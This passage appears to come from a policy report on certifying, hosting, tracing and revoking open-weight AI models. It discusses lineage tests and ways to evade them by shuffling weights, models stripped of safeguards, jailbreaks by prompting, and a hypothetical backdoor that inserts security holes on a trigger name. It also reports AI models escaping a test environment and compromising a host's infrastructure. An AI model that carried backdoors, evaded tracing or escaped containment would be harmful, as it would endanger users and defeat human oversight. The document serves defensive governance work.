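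Most of the slowdown comes from running the model without a graphics card. Schnabl and colleagues expect that graphics cards with built-in enclaves would reduce the slowdown to about fivefold, though very large models don't fit on one card. The user also has to trust the company that makes the hardware, in this case Amazon, and researchers have repeatedly found ways to attack enclaves. A certifier could repeat the test on several companies' hardware so that readers can choose which to trust, but then a flaw in any one company's hardware could leak the secret questions.

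In one step of the same design, the enclave compresses the original model and signs a statement containing the hashes of both versions. Anyone who finds the compressed file can then confirm which original it came from.

Cryptographers are working on methods that need no trusted chip. The developer publishes hashes of the data and the weights, along with a mathematical proof that a stated training program produced those weights from that data. The data itself can stay secret. Casper and colleagues report that such proofs take far too much computation for models with billions of weights and trillions of pieces of training data. They add that many safety procedures are hard to express in a form that a proof can cover, and they expect the method to be useful only in niche applications at best.

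### Tracing a model from its weights

All these records need the publisher's cooperation, which is often missing. Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen (2024) found in *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* that over 60% of the models on Hugging Face lacked information about which model they came from. When the weights are open, a certifier can instead look for traces of the parent model in the file itself.

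Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, use the fact that training starts from random weights. Each layer of a model contains thousands of small calculating units, whose order doesn't affect the model's answers. If two models started from different random weights, there is no particular reason for the first unit in a layer of one to resemble the first unit in the same layer of the other. If one model is a fine-tuned copy of the other, these units usually remain similar, because fine-tuning adjusts the units without rearranging them.

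The test pairs each unit in one model with a similar unit in the other, then measures how closely the pairs follow the original order. If a layer had only ten units, two unrelated models would match in exactly the original order about once in 3,628,800 (10!) tries. Real layers have thousands of units, so a strong match is practically impossible by chance.

Twenty-one models of the same design form 210 pairs, and the test identified all 69 that were related. It linked Llemma to its base model, Llama 2, even though Llemma had been trained on a further 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the amount used to train Llama 2. For every related pair, the probability of so close a match by chance (the p-value) was below 10⁻³⁰⁷.

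Such small p-values help a repository that makes many comparisons. If it checked a new model against 1,000 unrelated base models and counted any p-value below 0.01 as a match, it would expect ten false matches. With a threshold of one in a trillion, it would expect practically none, and that threshold would still have identified all 69 related pairs.

Someone who wants to hide a model's origin can shuffle the units after fine-tuning, which defeats this test without changing any answers. Zhu and colleagues therefore devised a second test. Each unit has two sets of incoming weights that must be shuffled together, so the test pairs the two models' units once using each set and checks whether the pairings agree. It still detected a derivative of Llama 2 after the researchers replaced any one of its 32 main processing blocks with a newly trained one. It also identified which layers of Llama 3.1-8B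 Meta had cut down to make the smaller Llama 3.2-3B. The second test has no proven false-alarm rate, although its results for the 141 unrelated pairs looked consistent with chance.

Neither test detects distillation, in which a developer trains a new model to imitate another's answers. Zhu and colleagues count the new model as independent because its training starts from its own random weights, but it may still have learned some of the older model's faults.

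### Family trees

Horwitz and colleagues reconstruct whole family trees of models by measuring the distance between the weights of every two models and linking the closest ones. In one tree of 21 models over three generations, this distance had a correlation of 0.99 with the number of steps between the models. The correlation doesn't measure how often the method links the wrong models.

Distance can't show which of two linked models came first. For this, the researchers use kurtosis, a measure of how many extreme values a set of numbers contains:

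kurtosis = average of (w − m)⁴ / (average of (w − m)²)²,

where w is a weight and m is the mean weight in the layer. They found that it rises during general training and falls during specialised fine-tuning. In a pair of fine-tuned models, the one with the higher kurtosis is therefore probably the parent. A standard algorithm then picks the set of links that fits the distances and directions best.

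The method assumes that related models share the same design and that every model has only one parent, so it can't represent a merged model. The user also has to know whether each model went through general or specialised training. Someone who understood the method could presumably try to disguise the weights, and Casper and colleagues list deliberate concealment among the unsolved problems.

Scale is another obstacle, since Hugging Face's 3.19 million models form about 5.1 trillion pairs. A certification scheme needs far fewer comparisons because its main task is to identify which certified model a new upload resembles. Comparing 2,500 new uploads a day with 1,000 certified base models takes 2.5 million comparisons, and many of those can be ruled out immediately because the models have different designs.

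### Tracing a model from its answers

If a company offers a model only through a website, outsiders can't compare its weights with another model's. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test that compares outputs instead. The test gives several models the same random beginnings of text, then compares how often the suspect model chooses the same next token as its possible parent with how often it agrees with unrelated "control" models.

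Suppose the suspect model's output matches the possible parent's on 45% of 3,000 prompts and the closest control model's on 30%. The standard error of the difference is about 1.25 percentage points, so the 15-point gap is about twelve times what chance would typically produce.

In trials on over 600 models with 30 million to 4 billion weights, 90% to 95% of the parents that the method named were correct, and it found 80% to 90% of the derived models. On the larger set of models, going from 500 prompts to 2,000 raised the share of derived models found from 56% to 77%, but lowered the share of named parents that were correct from 95% to 92%, because the test began to pick up similarities between unrelated models. Two medical models, for instance, may answer alike because they learned from similar texts. With only four randomly chosen control models, fewer than 10% of the parents named on that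 set were correct.

A repository shouldn't accuse a publisher on this evidence alone. Nikolić and colleagues also warn that heavy fine-tuning can hide a model's origin, and they did not test the method against people trying to evade it. A newer test, *Stemma* (2026), assumes that the suspect model's provider may know the general method but not the particular prompts, so a certifier using it would have to keep the prompts secret.

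A developer can also prepare for such disputes by adding a watermark, a hidden pattern in a model's weights or answers. Some watermarks depend on the program that chooses each word, which anyone running the model themselves can switch off. Watermarks in the weights are harder to remove, but according to Casper and colleagues, ordinary compression, fine-tuning, merging or pruning (cutting out parts of a model) can make current ones undetectable. Distillation can remove even some of the tougher ones. Finding a watermark is therefore useful evidence of a model's origin, but failing to find one does little to rule that origin out.

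### Checking one download

Suppose the council downloads Example-27B. The certificate gives the manifest's hash and the signer's address, releases@example.org. The council's computer hashes all 17 files and confirms that they match the manifest. It also confirms that the manifest's hash matches the certificate and that the signature belongs to the listed address, so the council has the certified model.

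But the files take up 54 gigabytes, too much for the council's graphics card. An employee finds a 14-gigabyte copy from an uploader called fastmodels, who describes it as "the same model, only smaller". Its hash doesn't match the original's. The mismatch could be harmless, since any compression changes the hash, but the copy could equally be a compressed version of a model that somebody has altered to remove its refusals. If fastmodels signed the copy, the signature shows only that it came from fastmodels.

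The council could run a lineage test, which would detect a completely different model under a false name. The test would not rule out a version of Example-27B with its refusals removed, because that version is also closely related to the original.

The best check is to repeat the compression. If fastmodels names the program, version and settings it used, the council's technician can compress the certified original the same way. Many compression programs produce the same file every time, and a matching hash would show that fastmodels changed nothing else.

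If the hashes differ, or fastmodels doesn't name the program, the technician can compare individual weights. Suppose a group of weights between −0.75 and 0.75 has been rounded to 16 evenly spaced values, 0.1 apart. Simple rounding moves a weight by at most 0.05. A weight of 0.32 should become 0.35, so if the copy has 0.65, something other than simple rounding has changed it. Some programs deliberately shift weights to cancel out rounding errors, so this difference doesn't prove tampering. A clean result doesn't rule out tampering either, since rounding can mask small changes.

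Even if the compressed copy matched exactly, it would still be uncertified, because a compressed file needs its own safety tests. Until a certificate lists that file's hash, the council should rent a computer large enough to run the original or ask the certifier to test the copy.

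## Setting up and running an accredited repository

The town council could check its download only because it already had the certificate. It would find such a certificate in an accredited repository. The repository's operator has to decide whether to store model files or only records about them, what to ask of developers, and how much testing it can afford.

### Three designs

A repository can be a register that points to files on other websites, a library that hosts the certified files itself, or a certified section of a general host such as Hugging Face.

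| Design | What the operator controls | Main cost | What happens when it fails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Register | The records | Staff | Links break or lead to altered files, which a hash check reveals |
| Hosting repository | The records and its own copies | Bandwidth, security and legal risk | Downloads stop, or an intruder changes a file and its record together |
| Certified section | The label, within the host's rules | Small, if the host pays for storage | Buyers mistake uncertified models for certified ones, or the host changes the rules |

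Hosting gives the operator the most control, since it can stop distributing a file as soon as a problem appears. But popular models are expensive to distribute. If each of Qwen3.8-27B's 7.52 million downloads had transferred all 54 gigabytes, the total would have been about 406 million gigabytes, which would cost about $4 million at an assumed price of one cent per gigabyte. The operator might also be liable if the weights contain copies of copyrighted works.

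A certified section reaches people where they already look for models, but the host has its own interests. If Nvidia owned Hugging Face, for example, the company running the section would also publish many of the models in it.

A new scheme should probably start with a register of certified files and keep one private copy of each for retests and disputes. Storing the copies is cheap when the public doesn't download them. General hosts could then show a label on any file whose hash is in the register, while the certifier would still control the record behind the label.

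Buyers can enforce a register themselves. Google Cloud's *Control access to Model Garden models* explains how an organisation can restrict its staff to a list of approved models. *The Custody Envelope Threshold* (Brandes, 2026) proposes a rule for when an organisation should let in an outside file. The organisation scores the file from 0 to 3 on how much power it will have, how exactly the organisation can identify it, how controlled its route into the organisation is, and how well the organisation can withdraw it. Direct use is defensible only if the identification, route and withdrawal scores are each at least as high as the power score.

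A model that a hospital uses in a regulated procedure scores 3 for power. A certificate with a signed hash could raise the identification score to 3, but a file that a doctor downloads directly from the internet scores 0 for its route. The hospital should therefore copy the certified file to an internal store and let staff use only that copy. Brandes's rule covers control of the file but not the model's behaviour, which a safety certificate would check separately.

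### What existing repositories check

According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*, the company scans every file for malware each time an uploader changes a repository, and warns users about unsafe ones. The main worry is pickle, an older file format that can run a program on the user's computer when the user loads the model. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* explains that the company lists the outside functions each pickle file calls and highlights suspicious ones, but that this is "not 100% foolproof" and users must check for themselves. A newer format, Safetensors, stores the weights without any program. Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* describes an additional check by Protect AI's Guardian, which has helped to find vulnerabilities in thousands of open models, as Özcan and colleagues note. All these scans look for harmful code, so they would not flag a model for explaining how to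 make a nerve agent.

Publishers can also "gate" a model, so that people must request access. Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* says the publisher can accept or reject each request and withdraw access later. Other services can also enforce the gate. For example, Microsoft checks that a customer has permission on Hugging Face before it runs a gated model for them.

Moderation relies heavily on complaints. When a user published GPT-4chan, a model trained on posts from a forum notorious for hate speech, in 2022, Hugging Face had no content policy to apply, and staff had to improvise a response. The company now has a policy, and anyone can report a repository, which opens a public discussion (Hugging Face's *Moderation* gives the steps). Hugging Face's *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* lists possible responses to models that its community flags as high risk, from making them less visible to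 disabling access.

Complaints don't catch everything. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported that after another host, Civitai, banned models that imitate real people, its users organised to preserve them by uploading them to Hugging Face. A repository that rejects a model can expect it to appear elsewhere.

Cloud companies are more selective, though mostly about whether a model will run securely. Hugging Face (2026) describes how models enter its collection in Microsoft's Foundry catalogue. Staff pick popular models, review their licences, and look for code that would run when the model loads. Microsoft builds and scans the software that runs the models, copies the weights to its own storage, and tests speed and compatibility. The published steps include no test of whether a model refuses harmful requests. Microsoft sells content filters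 separately, and its *Foundry Models overview* makes customers responsible for choosing a suitable model and reading its card. Hugging Face says the collection has more than 11,000 models, so this kind of screening works at a large scale.

Other cloud providers require less. AWS's *Use Custom model import to import a customized open-source model* requires a supported architecture, Safetensors files and, for text models, less than 200 gigabytes of weights. AWS also tells customers to make sure they comply with the licence. Google Cloud blocks models that Hugging Face's scans class as unsafe, but only flags those classed as suspicious, which customers can still run.

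The Digital Public Goods registry comes closer to an accredited repository. It lists open software, data and AI systems that serve the UN's development goals. Reviewers compare each entry with a nine-part standard, and approval lasts one year. Filtering the Digital Public Goods Alliance's *DPG Registry* for AI systems in 2026 returned three of its 243 entries, probably mainly because the standard requires open training data, which few developers provide. The Digital Public Goods Alliance (2026) accepts that this requirement excludes some useful systems trained on sensitive data, such as medical records. The Digital Public Goods Alliance's *Digital Public Goods Standard* also limits the review to a product's core design, so approval gives little information about how a hospital or ministry has set the product up.

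No country or health service appears to run a public repository that admits only open-weight models that have passed safety tests. The US Food and Drug Administration publishes a list of the AI-enabled medical devices it has authorised, but these are finished products for stated medical purposes, and hospitals generally can't download their weights.

### What model cards and licences leave out

Any repository depends on what developers write about their models. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face as of 11 January 2026.

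| What the developer provided | Models | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model card of any kind | 498 | 99.6% |
| Explicit licence | 425 | 85.0% |
| Safety-specific fields | 376 | 75.2% |
| Acceptable use policy | 106 | 21.2% |

The safety figure is probably too high. It seems to include every card that contains at least one word from a list based on a US government risk framework, and some of those words are very common. "Capabilities", for example, counts towards both information security and chemical, biological and nuclear dangers. Those were the two most frequent categories, with 288 and 256 models, perhaps because so many cards promote a model's coding or reasoning capabilities.

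Even model cards with a real safety section often contain only a general warning that the model may produce harmful content, with no account of what the developer tested or how the model failed. Many also omit which other models were used to develop this one, for instance to generate its training examples, so a buyer can't tell where its refusal behavior came from.

Popular models were no better documented than less popular ones. Chae and colleagues compared downloads with the number of safety-related words in each model's card, and downloads explained less than 1% of the variation. The developer mattered much more. Cards from Meta and Google tended to contain many such words, while Qwen's tended to contain few. Counting words is a crude measure, and the study covers only very popular models, but a repository still has good reason not to treat a high download count as a sign of careful documentation.

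The licences can also conflict with developers' restrictions on use. About 61% of the models used permissive licences, most often Apache 2.0, which covered 223 models. Apache 2.0 gives everybody broad rights to use, change and share the work. It sets out all the conditions for sharing, and none of them restricts what people use the work for. If a developer publishes a model under Apache 2.0 and also forbids its use for surveillance, the ban conflicts with the licence, and Chae and colleagues think the licence will often prevail.

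Qwen models, 19.2% of the sample, are an example. Most use Apache 2.0. Alibaba has a separate usage policy on its website, but the model cards and licences don't mention it, so Chae and colleagues left it out of their count. US courts have been sceptical of terms that users could reach only through a link and may not have noticed. Even a licence that includes use restrictions may be weak, because it rests largely on copyright, and courts may decide that weights have no human author and therefore no copyright.

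### A proposed safety card

Chae and colleagues want model cards, use policies and licences to agree. They drafted a version of Apache 2.0 that includes a use policy and covers a model's outputs and data. A developer who used it would give up the "open source" label, since the Open Source Initiative doesn't allow restrictions on fields of use.

They have also drafted a safety card. Its longest questions are about the model's origins: the exact base model, any merging, other models that supplied training examples or judged answers, and roughly how much of the data came from them. The developer then describes the safety training and what happened when people asked for harmful things directly, through role-play or over several turns. In one field, the developer states the least effort needed to get past the safeguards. Scores on standard safety tests are optional. The card applies to only one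 release, and anyone who modifies the model must update or replace the card.

A certifier can run safety tests without the developer's help, but it usually can't find out which models generated the training examples. The card's questions about origins are therefore the most useful part of an application. The certifier should replace the developer's test results with its own.

One of the four objections Chae and colleagues expect is that required disclosures can be costly and often fail to help people, as privacy notices have shown. They reply that model cards are for technically skilled readers. Many people who download weights do have those skills, but a small clinic may have no one who does, and a hobbyist may not finish a form several pages long. A repository could ask for a short card for low-risk models and write the plain summary for buyers itself.

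Developers may also describe their models too favourably. Chae and colleagues hope that this will be harder when the card has to match the policy and the licence, but a dishonest developer can easily write three documents that agree. Their other suggestion, outside audits, is a better answer. They concede that enforcement through lawsuits is difficult, and propose reputation systems, user reports and removal by the host. To researchers who fear new restrictions, they reply that clear rules would reduce legal uncertainty, and that describing a model is much less burdensome than limiting its use.

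### From submission to listing

A repository could handle an application like this:

1. The developer, or a sponsor such as the town council, submits the model's address, a safety card and the claim it wants certified. The developer supplies the training data in confidence if it can.
2. The repository downloads the public copy, computes the hash, checks the signature and scans the files for harmful code on an isolated computer.
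3. It compares the weights with those of certified base models to check the stated parent.
4. It reads the licence and the use policy. If they conflict, the developer has to say in writing which one applies.
5. It assigns a risk level, which determines the tests, and picks an accredited laboratory by lot.
6. The laboratory tests the model and its parent with the same requests and sends the results to the certifier and the developer.
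7. The developer has ten working days to point out factual errors. Someone at the certifier who took no part in the testing then makes the decision.
8. The repository publishes the record and adds it to a public log.

Refusals are harder to publish. Buyers would benefit from knowing that a model failed, and a public count of attempts discourages developers from applying repeatedly. But a list of models that failed because they were too good at designing pathogens would show people who want to make pathogens which models to use. In those cases the repository should tell the host and the relevant government institute first, and publish only that it did not issue a certificate.

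Here is what a record might look like for an invented translation model made by a volunteer:

| Field | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Model | Example-27B-Translate, version 1.2 |
| File hash | SHA-256 of the manifest, beginning 9f2c41 (the record gives all 64 characters) |
| Signer | anna@example.org |
| Parent model | Example-27B, certified; a comparison of weights supports this |
| Change | Full fine-tune on 60,000 pairs of sentences |
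| Claim | In ordinary use in English and French, gives serious help with the grave harms in annex A less than once in 10,000 requests for it (95% confidence) |
| Tests | No failures in 30,000 independent requests; fulfilled 11 of 440 less serious harmful requests (pass mark 14; parent 12) |
| Attacks | Two skilled testers got past the refusals within 6 hours by prompting alone |
| Training data | Inspected in full |
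| Certifier and laboratory | Example Certification; Example Test Laboratory, chosen by lot |
| Who paid | A town council |
| Limits | No claim about compressed copies, other languages, added tools or tampering |
| Issued and expires | 12 April 2027; 11 April 2028 |
| Status | Valid |

The row on attacks matters most to a buyer who plans to put the model on a public website, because the claim covers only ordinary use. The repository should also publish each record in a machine-readable format, so the software that loads a model can look up its status.

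### What the testing would cost

Suppose the repository receives 1,000 derivatives a month, just over 1% of the number that people upload to Hugging Face. If each one answers 30,000 requests with 500 tokens per answer, the total is

1,000 × 30,000 × 500 = 15 billion tokens.

This would cost $66,000 a month, or $66 per derivative, at $4.40 per million output tokens, the list price of the large open-weight model GLM-5.2. Many derivatives are much smaller. An 8-billion-weight model cost roughly $1.20 per million tokens on a rented graphics card in the earlier enclave experiment, and at that rate the monthly cost would be $18,000. At the speed in that experiment, one card would take about 868 days to generate a month's output, so the repository would need 29 cards running continuously, or fewer if it ran many requests at once.

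At the earlier rate of 1%, the automatic judge raises about 300 false alarms per model, so staff would have to read 300,000 answers a month to check them. At one minute each, that is 5,000 hours of work, or about 31 full-time staff. At $40 an hour, this would cost $200,000 a month, three times as much as generating the models' answers at the higher price.

Risk-based sampling reduces both costs. Suppose the repository classes 100 of the 1,000 models as high risk, for example because their parent model is uncertain or their training data covers biology or hacking. It runs the full test on all 100 and on a random tenth of the other 900. The remaining 810 models answer only 1,000 requests each.

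Suppose that 20 of the 1,000 models have a serious fault that shows up once in 2,000 requests, and that 12 of these are in the high-risk group. The full test will almost certainly reveal the fault. The short test reveals it with a probability of 1 − (1 − 1/2,000)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 39%. Of the eight faulty models in the low-risk group, the random full tests catch 0.8 on average and the short tests catch 2.8, so about 4.4 go undetected.

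| | Full test for all | Risk-based sampling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tokens | 15 billion | 3.3 billion |
| Cost of answers at $4.40 per million | $66,000 | $14,300 |
| Hours of reading | 5,000 | 1,085 |
| Faulty models missed, of 20 | Almost none | About 4 |

Sampling saves nearly 80% of the cost and misses about a fifth of the faulty models. The result depends on how well the repository sorts the applications. If all 20 faulty models looked harmless, the repository would miss about 11 of them. Uploaders who know the sorting rules will try to make their models look harmless, so the random full tests are worth keeping even when they rarely find anything.

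A model that passed only the short test can't have the same certificate as models that passed the full one. With no failures in 1,000 requests, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 0.3%, thirty times higher than with no failures in 30,000. Its record has to state the weaker claim, and a developer who wants the stronger one could pay for the remaining tests.

### Access tiers and staged release

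A repository can limit who has access to some of the models it hosts. Özcan and colleagues suggest that most models should stay fully open, but that developers should restrict models that pass a danger threshold and still have clear scientific value. Credentialed researchers could download such a model through a verified-access programme, as they do with genetic and health data from dbGaP in the United States and UK Biobank. Other researchers could use it in a sandbox, a controlled environment where they can run experiments but not copy the weights.

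A developer can also use these arrangements as stages. It might open a sandbox for three months, then allow verified downloads for six, and publish the weights if nobody has found a serious problem. Each stage lets more people look for faults while the developer can still change its mind. Özcan and colleagues add that some models may never become safe enough for the last stage, and that these access systems need ongoing funding and staff.

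Verified access protects the weights less well as more organisations receive them, because a single leak makes the model public. If 200 organisations have the weights and each has a 0.5% chance of leaking them in a year, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63%. A sandbox avoids most of this risk, but researchers who need to study or change the weights may find it too restrictive.

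Toh and Jain propose three tiers of models. Models for learning have deliberately limited abilities and can be open to all. Models for research and development require registration and identity checks that get stricter as the models become more capable. Frontier models are available only to vetted organisations, with no public weights. An assessor rates each model on its capability, its autonomy, the consequences of failure in its field, and its intended use and safety record. The highest rating decides the tier, so a small model that controls part of a power grid would be in the top tier even if it could do little else.

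They would have an independent body certify the tier, which seems right because developers benefit from a lower one. But their rule for removable safeguards would be hard to apply. A model whose safeguards people can remove would get the strictest conditions in its tier, or move up a tier until the developer supplied better evidence. All 21 open-weight models that Hossain and colleagues tampered with lost their safeguards, so the rule would apply to nearly every open model, including ones too weak to do much harm. A repository would do better to assign tiers by what a model can do after tampering.

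Tiers also apply only in the repositories that adopt them. If a developer has already published a model elsewhere, restricting it would inconvenience few people except honest users.

### Appeals and small developers

Developers will sometimes have good reasons to dispute a decision, for example if the automatic judge misclassified sarcasm in Kashmiri or the lineage test identified the wrong parent model. Hugging Face users can complain about a moderation decision by email, as ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy* explains, and those in the EU can then go to an outside dispute body.

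An accredited repository needs a similar appeals process, with a reviewer who had no part in the original decision and a published deadline. Any retest should follow the scheme's rules for repeat attempts, so that nobody can use an appeal to get an extra one. Outsiders should also be able to appeal against a listing, for instance if they think a model was trained on their medical records.

Small developers can be at a disadvantage even when the rules look neutral. Some models need custom code to run. Exoscale, a European cloud company, allows this for a list of trusted providers that includes Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and Qwen, while others have to request a review. Microsoft's Foundry makes a similar exception for verified organisations. These exceptions save review work, and a known company has more to lose from publishing malware. But exempting known companies from safety tests would be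 a mistake, because fine-tuning can accidentally damage their models too. A repository can treat a developer's record as one factor in setting the risk level, and let unknown developers build a record through models that pass. It should also publish how long applications take and how many succeed, separately for large and small developers, so outsiders can see whether the system favours one group.

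### What a badge should say

Most buyers will see the badge and never open the record. Hugging Face tells owners that a repository will "appear back as safe" once they remove a suspicious file. "Safe" is accurate as a description of the malware check, but a buyer could easily think it means the model behaves well. TRUSTe's customers probably made the same kind of mistake about its privacy seal.

A badge that reads "Harmful requests tested in English and French, valid to April 2028" is clumsier than "Certified safe" but much harder to misunderstand. The badge should be a live link to the register, because anyone can copy an image onto another model's page. Before launch, the repository could show the badge to a few hundred typical buyers and ask what they think it means. If many think it covers compressed copies, the repository should change the wording.

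### The repository's own security

A trusted repository is an attractive target because one altered file or record could reach thousands of organisations that no longer do their own checks. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* (Herbosch, 2026) describes how OpenAI models escaped a test environment in July 2026 and compromised part of Hugging Face's infrastructure.

An intruder who can change both a file and its listed hash can make a bad file look certified. To prevent this, the certifier should sign each record with a key that it keeps on a separate system, and require two people to approve every signature. A public log with copies at several outside organisations would reveal if someone had replaced a record. Buyers' software should reject a file if the log and the register don't match.

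The secret test questions also need protection. Someone who steals them can train a model to pass, and nothing in the model's answers would look wrong. Laboratories could each hold a different part of the collection, so that one theft doesn't expose everything, and replace some of the questions every month. They could also compare scores on old and new questions, since a model that does much better on the old ones was probably trained on them.

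## Monitoring certified models and withdrawing certificates after release

A repository can protect its own records, but it cannot control copies of a model that people have already downloaded. If somebody finds a serious fault, the certifier can withdraw the certificate within hours, but users decide whether to stop using the model, and the certifier may not know who they are.

### What a certifier can still do

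OpenAI could reverse its GPT-4o update in April 2025 because the model ran on OpenAI's own servers, so customers got the older version without doing anything. With gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, it could only have published a corrected file and asked people to switch. Casper and colleagues point out that withdrawing an open-weight model from service can still make it much harder to get.

A certifier has even less control than the developer. It can retest the file, publish a warning, suspend the certificate during an investigation, revoke it, and write to the users it knows about, but it cannot recall copies, see how people use them in private or force anyone to update. It also knows few of the users, since most people download models without telling it. Email alerts would help, as would software that checks the certificate's status each time it loads the model, though users can switch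 off that check or work offline.

Withdrawing a certificate works best when the fault hurts the model's own users. If a model secretly adds security holes to the code it writes, its users will want to stop using it as soon as they find out. But if a model turns out to give good advice on making nerve agents, the people who would misuse it have no reason to delete it, and a detailed announcement might attract more of them.

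Because the weights stay the same, repeating a test mostly gives the same result. A retest should cover what has changed, such as new attacks and better software around the model. A certifier could send each certified model 1,000 new requests a month based on the latest published attacks. At 500 tokens an answer and GLM-5.2's list price, this would cost $2.20 per model a month. A new kind of attack, or a tool that makes similar models much more capable, would justify a full retest.

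### A procedure for revocation

A certifier could handle a reported fault like this:

1. **Report.** Anyone may report a fault, anonymously if they wish. The report gives the file's hash, the prompt, the software and the settings.
2. **Reproduction.** A laboratory downloads the same file and repeats the request, at least 100 times if the answers vary.
3. **Severity.** The certifier classes the fault as critical if it could lead to deaths or let outsiders into users' computers, as serious if it breaks a claim in the certificate, and otherwise as minor.
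4. **Notice.** The developer gets one day to respond to a critical fault and ten working days for a serious one. If it doesn't reply, the process continues.
5. **Status change.** The certifier suspends the certificate at once for a critical fault, without waiting for the developer. It revokes the certificate if the fault is real, and publishes the date, the reason and advice for users.
6. **Derivatives.** The certifier decides which derivatives to suspend and which to retest, and tells their developers and the hosts.

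A laboratory can reproduce a reported failure more easily with an open-weight model than with a closed one, because it can get the exact file that the reporter used. But one bad answer doesn't disprove a claim about a rate. If a certificate is for a rate of less than one failure in 10,000 ordinary requests, a model that only just meets the limit will still fail about three times in 30,000. Such a model would fail seven or more times in only about one in 30 tests of that size, so seven failures would be good grounds for revoking the certificate.

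Certificates need a separate rule for backdoors, because a backdoor may not affect the failure rate in ordinary use. The terms should let the certifier revoke a model's certificate for any confirmed backdoor.

The certifier can lift a suspension if the report was wrong. It should not restore a revoked certificate, because a corrected model is a new file and needs its own certificate.

### A fault in a base model with 200 derivatives

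Suppose a researcher discovers that Example-27B, a certified base model, adds a security hole to code when the prompt contains a certain company's name. A laboratory reproduces the fault in 60% of attempts. The certifier classes it as critical and suspends the base model's certificate the same day. The register lists 200 certified derivatives of the model.

| Derivatives | Number | First day | Next step |
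| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Compressed copies | 70 | Suspend | Compress the corrected base model and retest |
| Adapters | 50 | Suspend | Retest with the corrected base model |
| Full fine-tunes | 55 | Mark "under review" | Test for the fault within two days |
| Merges | 15 | Mark "under review" | Test for the fault within two days |
| Any type, certified only for openness | 10 | Leave valid, with a warning | None |

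The certifier suspends the compressed copies because rounding usually changes a model's behaviour little. It also suspends the adapters because people run them together with the faulty base model. Full fine-tuning or merging might have removed the fault, so it makes sense to check those 70 models first. Testing each one with 300 coding requests that contain the company's name takes 10.5 million tokens in total, which costs about $46 at GLM-5.2's price.

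Say 45 of the 70 still have the fault. The certifier suspends them on the second or third day. The other 25 produce no security holes in 300 attempts, so by the 3/n rule each has a failure rate below 1% with that trigger. They might still respond to a slightly different name, so the certifier runs a full test of 30,000 requests on each before the review ends. The tests cost $66 per model, or $1,650 in total, and people need about 125 hours to check the automatic judge's false alarms.

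If the fault could kill someone, two days would be too long to wait, so the certifier should suspend all 190 derivatives whose certificates cover behaviour. This would be briefly unfair to the developers of the 25 sound models.

Other faults spread differently. If the base model's developer had forged its data licences, every derivative would inherit the problem, and no test of behaviour could clear any of them. A fault in the template for formatting conversations would affect only the derivatives that had copied it.

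The register would not include derivatives that nobody submitted for certification. Lineage tests can find some of them on public hosts. But for a base model as popular as Qwen, the 200 derivatives whose developers a certifier could contact directly might be a tiny share of all its derivatives.

### Derivatives made for abuse

Some people make derivatives specifically to cause harm. Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, found almost 35,000 public variants of image models designed to depict identifiable people. People had downloaded these variants, most of them hosted on Civitai, almost 15 million times since November 2022. Of the 2,000 examined more closely, 96% targeted women, with no sign that the women had consented. The subjects ranged from global celebrities to Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers. Casper and colleagues report that altered open-weight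 image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

Many of the variants' descriptions signalled sexual use, which the hosts' terms forbade. Hawkins and colleagues didn't generate any images, so they had to judge each variant's purpose from its name, tags and description. On Civitai they searched for the site's own "Celebrity" tag. The host could have run the same search, so difficulty finding the models doesn't explain its failure to remove them. Models with neutral names are harder to find, and Casper and colleagues say that hosts can struggle to identify and remove models that break their rules.

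For text models, *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) identified 11,598 "uncensored" models, which were altered to remove their safeguards, among more than 700,000 on Hugging Face. The number of new ones rose from 42 in April 2023 to 872 in March 2025. They averaged 15,461 downloads, but only about 8% had more than 10,000, so a few popular models account for most of the downloads.

10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) distinguishes between people who remove models' safeguards and people who repackage the resulting models. It counted 3,471 original uncensored models and 8,164 compressed copies on Hugging Face from January 2024 to March 2026. After a tool released in late 2025 made it possible to remove safeguards with a single command, the number of new originals rose from about 89 a month to about 338.

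These figures have a large margin of error. An AI model sorted the search results in one pass, nobody checked its accuracy, and the search left out other hosts, such as China's ModelScope. "Uncensored" is also partly a marketing label. In earlier research that 10a Labs cites, models described this way complied with 74% of unsafe requests.

The counts suggest that a host should act against compressed copies as well as originals. If Hugging Face had removed only the originals, 70% of the files would have remained. Three accounts made 52% of the compressed copies, so removing their uncensored models would have eliminated about 36% of all the files. Banning the accounts outright would be blunter, since one of them had published more than 26,000 models, only 364 of which were uncensored copies.

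Another of the three, with 936 copies, has since disappeared from Hugging Face along with its models. 10a Labs says the copies "continue to persist" elsewhere, but does not say how many survived or how often people use them.

### What the British cyber warning leaves open

On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks that use AI. In its post, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, the NCSC says it thinks attacks have become faster and cheaper largely because hacking frameworks are widely available, "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". Hacking frameworks are programs that let an AI model carry out much of an attack by itself. Security testers originally built them to find weaknesses in their clients' systems. Illegal resellers sell unauthorised access to closed models. (Martin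 (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, quotes the post at length.)

The statement does not show that open models caused the rise. The NCSC doesn't say how many attackers used open models and how many bought access to closed ones, or whether the open models had lost their safeguards. The frameworks might have caused much the same rise with either kind of model. In July, a source told Axios that hackers were still more likely to use Claude and ChatGPT, because open models took more expertise and computing power (*AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier*, 2026). That was before the rise began, and better open models have come out since, so this may have changed.

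Investigators could help settle the question by recording which model each attacker used, when they can find out. The NCSC says ordinary good security would prevent nearly everything it has seen. For now, such security will probably protect a town council better than any action against model files.

### Who can act against uncertified copies

A certifier has no authority over copies that never had a certificate, but other organisations can restrict them.

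| Who | What they can do | What they miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
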